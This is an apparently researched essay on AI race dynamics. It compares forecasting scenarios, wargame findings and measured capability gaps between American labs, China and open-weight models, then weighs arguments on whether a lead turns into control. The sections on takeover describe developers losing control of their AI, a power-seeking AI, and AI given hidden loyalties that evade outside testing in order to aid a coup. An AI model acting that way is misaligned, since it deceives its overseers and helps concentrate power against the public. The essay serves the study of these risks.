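The New '90s is the only scenario with a lead measured in calendar time. In it, other countries build AGI more than a year after the United States and take years longer to put it to use. Pavel and colleagues give several possible reasons, including export controls, better protection against theft, and foreign researchers' failure to find methods that need fewer chips. The US government controls the technology and decides who else may benefit.

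In one future, the US government takes direct control mainly because AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so letting everyone use it would be dangerous. In the other, which has a coalition of democracies, defence keeps up with attack, and American companies and universities can use AGI widely. The United States gains an advantage in both futures. Whether its government also takes direct control at home depends on the balance between attack and defence, and a longer lead wouldn't necessarily change that.

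The label "one leader" covers quite different situations. In The AGI Coup, a few companies race each other, and their haste is part of the reason they lose control of their AI. In Authoritarian Advantage, China does not need the best models, because its advantage comes from using AI for surveillance, industry and government. Measuring a lead by who has the best model might miss that kind of power completely.

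Pavel and colleagues call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor, a view they often heard in their 26 interviews. Their scenarios can't test this view. They wrote one future for every combination of centralisation and outcome, so a single leader is followed by American success exactly as often as by Chinese success. They also chose futures for their possible impact, not their likelihood, so counting the good and bad outcomes wouldn't show whether centralised or decentralised development is safer.

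### What happens when people play the race

Players in a game make the choices that a scenario's writers would make for them, so they can surprise the game's designers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing countries and two playing technology companies. At least 39 sessions included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

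In each turn, teams divide their research effort and choose up to two other actions, such as spying, making a treaty or nationalising a company. They choose without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out all the results together. Research moves a team up two tracks of numbered levels, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error. A lead is a difference in levels, and it has no fixed equivalent in months because how long it lasts depends on what the teams do next.

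Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which left several powers instead of one. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors, which was hard to achieve and usually happened only when a government imposed it.

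The frequent ties are some evidence against assuming that one project will finish far ahead, but the game's rules may contribute to them. The game counts two teams as tied if they reach the top level in the same turn, although in reality one might have got there weeks or months earlier, which could be a large lead during takeoff.

Races in the games often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. China threatens or uses force in Arms Race too, and may do so in Mushroom Cloud Computing. A follower that can't catch up may still be able to attack data centres or chip factories, so a long lead in research doesn't guarantee the leader time to use it. After running the games, the facilitators were much more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. This reverses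 the deal that Aschenbrenner wants to offer China.

It is unclear how often any of this happened. The evidence comes from three facilitators' recollections, supported by written records of only 17 of the 43 games. The same three people helped design the game and judged the results of players' actions, including how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. They summarize the twelve patterns using words like "often" and "generally" and don't separate games by the leader's starting margin, so they give no estimate of what a longer or shorter lead would have changed.

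Players in the AI Futures Project's exercises about AI takeover may be more willing to sign a treaty than real officials would be. Kokotajlo has said that such treaties often happen, but his remark could cover exercises with quite different starting leads.

Players' beliefs about a lead can also affect what they do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought that the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Believing in a decisive lead may make people willing to give up checks on power, or people who already favour drastic action may find the belief attractive. The exercises don't show which explanation is right, but in either case officials could concentrate power before anyone knew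 whether the lead was decisive.

A game could test the effect of a lead more directly. Organisers would write one starting position, vary only the size of the lead, and randomly assign groups of players to the different versions. They would need many games to get a reliable result. Suppose they split 43 games between two versions, and a coup happened in 4 of the 21 games with a short lead and 9 of the 22 with a long one. Coups would be about twice as common with the long lead, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would only show how those players behaved under those rules, and real leaders might behave differently.

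## How far apart leading developers have been in 2025 and 2026

The scenarios and essays assume leads of one month to two years. Analysts have also measured real gaps between the first and second American companies, between the United States and China, and between closed and open-weight models, mostly by comparing test scores. In 2025 and 2026 the best American company usually led the next by weeks, or at most a few months, while Chinese and open-weight models were usually several months behind. These figures depend heavily on the method, and different analysts have put the same Chinese model two, five and eight months behind.

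### From test scores to months

Most estimates start from an index that combines many tests into one score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, run by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. To measure a follower's lag, analysts usually count back from its model's release to the release of the first leading model that scored at least as high.

Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. At that rate, open-weight models would take about seven months to close the average gap of 8 points they had in early 2026, although counting back gives only four months. The lead over them may therefore have been closer to seven months, if their developers were improving at the usual pace.

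Percentage gaps are harder to interpret. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. The previous year's edition put the gap at 1.7%, so it has grown slightly if Stanford measured both in the same way. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long delay. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, 4% below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier.

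### The first and second American companies

First place on Epoch AI's index has passed from one company to another at least eight times since the start of 2025. Google took it from OpenAI in March 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and each time OpenAI took it back within 23 days. Anthropic was ahead by the beginning of September 2026, and OpenAI regained the lead that month with GPT-6 Astra.

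The table below shows how long each lead lasted, in days until a second company released a model that scored at least as high. The scores and release dates are from Epoch AI.

| Leading model | First match from another company | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI), 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI), 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
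| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 5 March 2026 | None by 19 May | More than 75 |

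The median lead was 56 days, and the longest completed lead was about three and a half months. These figures fit the AI Futures Project's revised guess of zero to two months much better than the three to nine months in *AI 2027*. OpenAI's leads tended to last longer than Google's, which were all under a month.

Some of these changes of leader may not be real. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about 0.3, but each score is uncertain by several points either way. But overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equal. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that lets Epoch AI compare two models directly.

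By autumn 2026 the two leading companies were very close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At a pace of 14 points a year, that two-point lead amounts to less than two months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had tied with Astra on the index by 23 October, so Anthropic needed at most about six weeks to catch up.

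After OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November, which company led depended on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had the top two scores on Epoch AI's index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. The model came first on SemiAnalysis's GDPx, a test of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, with 19.3% to Fable 5.2's 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

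Google, the third company, has been further behind, though the gap has changed quickly. In early September, its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, about what OpenAI's best model had scored six months earlier. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. Argon tied with Fable 5.1, which had come out on 1 September, so Google was four to six weeks behind that model, depending on which release counts. Kan and colleagues still think Google is well behind. Its best model scored 10.9% on GDPx in late November, less than the 12% Opus 5.5 had scored when the test opened at the start of the month.

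A new leading model also doesn't always put a new company in the lead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko listed 12 public leaderboards on which it had taken first place. An Anthropic model had already been first on at least five of them. On another, for three-dimensional design, Fable 5 displaced Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model.

### The United States and China

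Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that set a new record on the index was American, so the United States has stayed ahead even as American companies kept overtaking one another.

The 14-month gap probably dates from when Chinese developers had yet to match GPT-4. More recent estimates are only slightly shorter. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model at the time, and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In October the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between American models released in March and April.

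China's closed models don't seem to be better than its open-weight ones. In April, Alibaba previewed its closed Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day that Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, and Kimi scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models, but American companies have them too.

Europe is about as far behind as China, or slightly further. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

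### One Chinese model, three different lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on Artificial Analysis's index, matches it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on 17 February. The two releases were 66 days (2.2 months) apart, the shortest gap in the chart.

Epoch AI's index gives a longer lag for the same two models. Sonnet 4.6 was already behind the frontier when it came out. It scored 152.6, but Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If V4 Pro is as good as Sonnet 4.6, it is as good as the American frontier was in November, and the lag is 157 days, or 5.2 months. The two calculations differ only in the date they use for when American companies first reached that level.

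CAISI's figure of eight months comes from tests of cybersecurity, software development, maths, natural science and abstract reasoning. Eight months before April 2026 was August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Commenters on the LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* found a gap of five months when matching against several models from November 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, and eight or nine months when matching against Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

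CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead of China, which is a reason to check its result. The LessWrong analysts, who have no such interest, put open-weight models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. CAISI also found that V4 Pro did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. The eight-month figure is therefore believable for hard problems the model hasn't seen, while 2.2 months may be closer to the difference ordinary customers notice.

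### Closed and open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the newest estimate of the open-weight gap. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, whose scale stays the same over time, and counts from the day each model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
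| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the index, matched Fable 5.1 when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a figure from just after a release understates the usual gap.

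Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on 3 December, when Fable 5.2 was already at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. Closed models took 84 days to gain the 14 points between Ergo's level and Kimi's. At roughly that pace, an open-weight developer would need about six months to gain the 31 points between Kimi and Fable 5.2.

Most other measures put the lag at three to five months. Epoch AI's estimate was four months in 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an independent testing group that estimates the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. On this measure, the best closed models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The gap may be larger for office work. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its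 own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis.

The open-weight gap is sometimes used as a stand-in for the gap with China, because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. This works fairly well at present, but the two gaps need not match. On Raschka's figures, China's best open-weight model is about three months ahead of America's best open-weight model and about three months behind America's best closed models.

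### What the scores miss

All these figures compare models that people outside the company can test. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it only on 16 April 2025. If the announced version was as good as the released one, Google wasn't really ahead in March 2025. xAI took about six and a half months to match o3 counting from the announcement, and less than three counting from the release. The longer figure probably overstates the gap, because xAI must also have had Grok 4 for some time before releasing it. But it shows that a company could be six months ahead internally even when the gaps between released models are only a few weeks.

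OpenAI may have been behind Anthropic for much of the period from March to mid-May 2026. It seemed comfortably ahead because no other company released a model that matched GPT-5.4 Pro during that time. But Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview to partners in early April, and that model outscored OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

Developers can also choose tests that suit them. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published with the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third overall, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but a reader who relied on Moonshot's tests might have thought Kimi K3 the better of the two. Training on material that resembles the tests can also make a model look better than it is.

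A developer can lead in one skill and trail in another, which a single overall score doesn't show. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index, but scored 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If coding matters most for automating AI research, Anthropic might have been the leader when OpenAI had the highest overall score. Comparisons between countries also depend on the skill measured. On one Artificial Analysis test of business workflows, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 62%, behind Astra's 69% but ahead of the 60% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

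Some scores also reflect what a model refuses to do. Kan and colleagues found that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored highest in biology, probably because its rivals refused more tasks. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably use their own models without those filters, so the public scores understate the capabilities available inside the companies.

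The choice of tests matters even more over several years. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of AI into eras and compares models on the tests that defined the frontier in each. Open-weight models can catch up on one era's tests just as closed models move on to something new.

Distillation is a harder problem because it does improve the follower's model. A company that trains on a rival's answers can quickly close a gap that it couldn't have closed alone. The measured lag then includes the time it takes to copy a released model. In most takeoff scenarios the leader keeps its best models to itself, so followers would have much less to copy. Today's lags may therefore understate the lead that a secretive company would have, unless followers stole its models.

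### Will the gaps last?

Open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months if the trends reported by Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, continued. By its figures, the length of task that open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla also warns that the gap resets whenever closed companies release new models.

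One such forecast has already failed. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), written that June, took the shrinking gap between open models and the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index and extended the trend in a straight line to zero on 3 December, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date. Dborin had not taken this projection seriously. Across 18 separate tests, the average gap had stayed just under five months for the whole period, and much of the apparent catching up came from coding.

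The gaps could also widen. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that closed companies could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. Developers of open-weight models can't easily do this, because other people run the models and keep the data. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) compares the present pattern to a rubber band that keeps pulling followers back towards the leaders. Späth thinks the pattern's future depends on a contest between companies trying to protect their leading models and others trying to reproduce them at lower cost.

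Compute is the main reason to expect a wider gap for China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the site's buildings, estimated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and calculated how many Huawei chips would fill the buildings.

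SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the computing power of the Chinese data centre at Horinger. Two other Chinese sites might match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Horinger holds only about a tenth of the Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip, that Huawei has sold, but all the 910Cs sold by March 2026 would together have only about three-fifths of Colossus 2's computing power.

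The chip shortage looks likely to continue. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030, but think export controls make the company unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

A developer with much less compute can still be only a few months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. Repeating what another developer has done seems to take much less compute than doing it first.

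By a rough calculation, the whole Horinger site could repeat a training run the size of GPT-5's, about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in 24 days, and Colossus 2 could do it in less than two. This assumes that an H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that training uses 40% of that. China has enough compute to reproduce last year's frontier, but an American company with a site like Colossus 2 could try many more ideas in the same time. This gap would matter more if AI took over research and experiments became the main limit on progress. In that case, an American lead of seven months could grow even if Chinese companies kept learning from American ones.

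### Which assumed leads match the measurements

The table compares the leads that forecasters assume with public gaps measured since the start of 2025, except where it gives an earlier figure.

| Assumed lead | First to second American company | United States to China | Closed to open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Within the range | Too short | Too short |
| Two months | Within the range, and close to the median | Only on the measures most favourable to China | Only just after a release |
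| 3 to 9 months | Only the bottom of the range | Within the range | Within the range |
| 12 to 24 months | Far too long | Only the 14-month maximum since 2023 | Too long |

The one-month version of *AI 2027* has the most realistic starting point. It puts two American companies a month behind OpenBrain and China more than six months behind, and both gaps are close to those in Epoch AI's data. The original story was about right to put China six months behind in mid-2026, but it gave OpenBrain a similar lead over other American companies, which is longer than any lead between American companies in the public data. That would be plausible only if the lead were hidden in unreleased models, as may have happened with o3.

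The two-month lead over China in August 2027 is shorter than most estimates for 2026, but in the story the lead is short because of a theft, and public data don't rule that out. Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead is much further from present conditions. Even 12 months is 50% longer than CAISI's estimate of eight months, which is among the largest made for a Chinese model in 2026.

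## Arguments over whether a lead turns into control

The best American AI companies were usually only weeks or a few months apart in 2025 and 2026. In most industries, nobody would expect such a short lead to give one company power over its rivals, let alone over a government. For that to happen in AI, the leading project would have to pull much further ahead in capability before a follower caught up, then turn its better AI into weapons, money or influence before anyone stopped it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Other ways to seize power depend less on the lead over rivals than on who inside the leading project can use the best AI.

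### Comparing the lag with the takeoff

Bostrom set out the classic argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he compared the leader's lead with the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few days and the follower is a month behind, the leader has superintelligence before the follower's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts 20 years, the same follower goes through almost all of it alongside the leader, and other projects have time to join them.

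*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, lists Bostrom's three kinds of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). Kokotajlo and Lifland's median of about a year is a moderate takeoff, the kind for which comparing the lead with the length of the takeoff is least conclusive. With a one-year takeoff and a two-month lead, the follower starts its own takeoff while the leader still has ten months to go.

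The leader might still win if progress accelerates, as Bostrom expected, after the "crossover", when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Two months near the end of takeoff could then bring far more progress than two months at the start. According to a blog summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought this made the leader more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a fast takeoff.

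*The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the first power-seeking AI can probably stop later systems from gaining as much power if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next one. This may require a longer lead than takeoff alone does, because power may take longer to build than intelligence. Suppose a project finishes takeoff in three months but needs two more years to build factories and weapons. A follower six months behind would also have superintelligence for the last 18 months of that buildup.

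### Hoarding innovations in a slower takeoff

Many people who expected a slower takeoff thought it ruled out a decisive strategic advantage, because no project could invent more than the rest of the world combined. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a project wouldn't need to. He assumed, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had forecast, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier, citing Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910 as one example. If history ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might be worth as much as those 30 years.

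A project could build such a lead by keeping secrets. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published innovations plus its own unpublished ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead. If the world publishes 100 innovations a year, the leader keeps 10 to itself and its closest rival keeps 8, then the leader produces only a small share of the total, but its advantage over that rival grows every year.

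Kokotajlo didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research, since humans would still do much of the spying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought investors would put up with years of losses, as Google's parent company was doing with DeepMind at the time. Given Christiano's forecast, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

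Readers, including Christiano, objected that hoarding the technology is expensive, because a company that sells it can spend the income on more research and chips. In an economy growing that fast, a secretive project funded by investors would soon fall behind, because anyone rich enough to fund it one year would be relatively poor three years later. Kokotajlo accepted part of this and suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project.

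Another reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can sell access to an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now sell their models this way, so hoarding is much cheaper than the objection implies. Distillation is a weakness in the plan, but a company could guard against it by selling last year's model and keeping the newest one for its own research.

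The discussion of leaks was less conclusive. In response to the example of Britain, which tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, Kokotajlo argued that a whole economy leaks much more than one company does, so a coalition of followers would probably lose more secrets to the leader than it gained. Readers also disagreed about whether a follower could learn to use stolen code within a few months. One compared AI to battleships. Whenever a new design appeared, every country with good enough shipyards switched to it and the race started again. On this view, lasting leads come from infrastructure, which is harder to steal. The theft in *AI 2027* fits the comparison, because DeepCent gets OpenBrain's model but not its chips.

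Readers also objected to the historical examples. One thought the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, when no country's industry could have supplied enough of it. The same reader noted that American forces suffered a political defeat in Afghanistan against people armed largely with weapons from the 1980s. Another reader noted that the 30-year figure applies to great powers. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year had about one hundred-thousandth of the world's income, so it would have to grow enormously before the comparison applied. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés, who had few soldiers and little money when he landed in Mexico but ruled it within three years.

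A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo identified a more basic mistake and called one of his main arguments "importantly flawed". He now thought that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely the speed-up is shared. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, each week of lead represents ten times as much progress, but the follower also needs only a tenth of the time to do the same work. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if the leader speeds up earlier than the follower or by a larger factor.

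Kokotajlo still thought that a slow takeoff could end with one project able to take over. But the correction matters to anyone who applies a lead measured today to a takeoff. A project that automates its research two months before its nearest rival gets two months of faster progress that the rival doesn't have. If both automate at the same time, the acceleration by itself adds nothing to the leader's advantage.

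### When an economic lead compounds

The objection about trade assumes that the leader keeps its AI to itself. In RAND's report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma instead models a leader that uses its AI throughout its economy. The model tracks the gaps between two countries or blocs in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have to run it.

Each of these gaps can widen the others. Better AI gets wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the AI, as well as income the leader can spend on more hardware. But the follower copies the leader's technology, the leader runs out of new places to use AI, and shortages of chips or electricity hold the leader back.

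In the simplest case there is plenty of hardware, and two equations describe what happens after the initial head start is over:

- change in the quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × use gap
- change in the use gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × use gap

Sytsma writes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as Greek letters. The numbers *a* and *d* describe how each gap would change by itself. If *a* is −0.14, the quality gap halves about every five years. The number *b* measures how much the AI improves from wider use, and *c* measures how much its use grows as it improves. When *a* and *d* are both negative, the lead fades if *a* × *d* is larger than *b* × *c*, and grows if *a* × *d* is smaller.

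Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would shrink on its own. The lead also grows whenever *a* is positive, that is, whenever better AI directly speeds up further improvements in AI.

This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the lead, so even a tiny lead eventually becomes enormous above it, and even a very long one fades below it. Sytsma tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months in thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. Outside advantages widen the gaps during a head start, so a 12-month head start doesn't mean the follower is 12 months behind. The first figure in each cell below is for economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity, and the second is for those where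 it responds slowly.

| Head start | Simulations in which the lead fades | Simulations in which the leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long barely changes how often the lead fades, but it makes extreme gaps more common because leads that would grow anyway start out larger.

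The percentages are weak evidence of how likely any of this is in reality. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five-eighths of the simulations AI improvement feeds on itself by assumption. These made up 96% of the simulations that ended with a hundredfold gap. In almost all the others, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Sytsma also notes that runaway leads would be less common if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, which the model doesn't include.

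Whether a lead turns into control depends a lot on whether AI research would speed itself up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and think it could. They rely mainly on estimates from three areas of AI research, which suggest that growth in the number of AI researchers would more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. But they describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. If experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, a shortage of chips might prevent the acceleration.

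Economic dominance would also usually take a long time. The essay version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap if AI improvements speed up further improvement, with the fastest cases taking about three. Without that feedback, the median is 14.5 years. In *AI 2027*, the winner is clear long before that. An economic lead could matter more if takeoff is slow, or if several countries get through it without any of them taking over.

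The follower has time to respond, but it needs to do so early. In one set of simulations, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-feeding improvement, but in only 12% with it. Sytsma doesn't claim the richer bloc could force others to obey it. The model has no wars or alliances, and its AI always does what its owners want.

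### Seizing power from inside a project

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about what happens when AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part in a coup. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A small group might therefore need to control only part of an automated army to seize power.

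How much of a lead a coup requires depends on the method. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. If a crisis rushed the robots into service without clear rules for illegal orders, they might help with a coup. This wouldn't require any technological lead, because the robots could come from ten equally good companies.

An executive who wanted to plant hidden loyalties in an AI would need control over its training and a way to hide the plan from colleagues. A lead over other companies isn't strictly necessary, but it makes the plot harder to detect. In one of Forethought's fictional examples, the head of a single government project has AI build secret loyalties into everything it designs, including drones and tanks. Outside experts test the weapons and find nothing, because the project's AI is so far ahead of theirs.

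Hacking an automated army requires a large advantage. The attackers would have to break into many systems at about the same time, while the defenders used AI to find and fix the same weaknesses. Secretly building a new army would also take a lead, along with factories, materials and enough time to finish before anyone noticed. Building a new army is the only one of Forethought's four military routes that works even if the state hasn't yet deployed autonomous weapons.

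Forethought doesn't give a minimum lead for any of these. The closest it comes is an estimate by Davidson, who thinks there is a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the difference between GPT-2, a barely coherent OpenAI model from 2019, and ChatGPT.

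That would be a huge gap, but it might not be enough for a coup. ChatGPT couldn't have overthrown a government whose best AI was GPT-2. A coup depends on whether the stronger AI can do something dangerous that its opponents can't stop, and we can't infer that from the number of years between two models. Davidson himself also estimates that progress in those four months would more likely than not be slower.

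The same four months could come from delaying a model's release, even without a lead over competitors. Suppose two companies have equally good AI and both keep it private for four months. Each company's leaders are four months ahead of the public, and probably of the courts and the legislature too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a guide to governing AI that companies use internally, includes an imaginary case of this kind. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model, and without proper oversight they start using it to gain power for themselves.

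A close competitor might not be able to do much about this, because its employees can't read the other company's internal records and may not know that anything is wrong. But it could provide equally good AI to the government, auditors or the other company's board. Forethought worries that a single leading project would be difficult to audit, and that the government and army would depend on it for all their AI. A short company lead reduces both problems if the people doing the checking can use the competitor's best models.

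### Will followers catch up in time?

Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall but lists some reasons why it might not. More than twenty groups have trained some of the most expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. The cost of training the best model was rising about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold. Theft and growing profits might also bring in more competitors. Forethought thinks these reasons are weaker than those for concentration.

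Whether followers catch up also depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare a leading developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the second developer keeps improving, but more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On measures without a maximum, the gap normally closes only if scores rise extremely slowly with computing power, more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm.

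Similar measures of the same skill can therefore give opposite results. In one of their examples, two software engineers use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Success can't go above 100%, so a cheap model will eventually be nearly as useful to the first engineer as the best one. The second wants to give the AI longer and longer tasks, and will keep benefiting from a better model.

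If the leader gets 99% of answers right and the follower gets 90%, and they later reach 99.99% and 99.9%, the gap has shrunk from nine percentage points to 0.09. But the follower still makes ten times as many mistakes.

The lead in calendar time can grow while the gap in test scores disappears. If better chips and algorithms triple what every developer gets for its money each year, and the leader also triples its spending each year, the leader's effective computing power grows ninefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. If they start level, the follower needs four years to get where the leader was after two, and ten years to get where the leader was after five. On a test with a maximum score, both would eventually be close to 100%, and the growing lag would hardly affect their scores.

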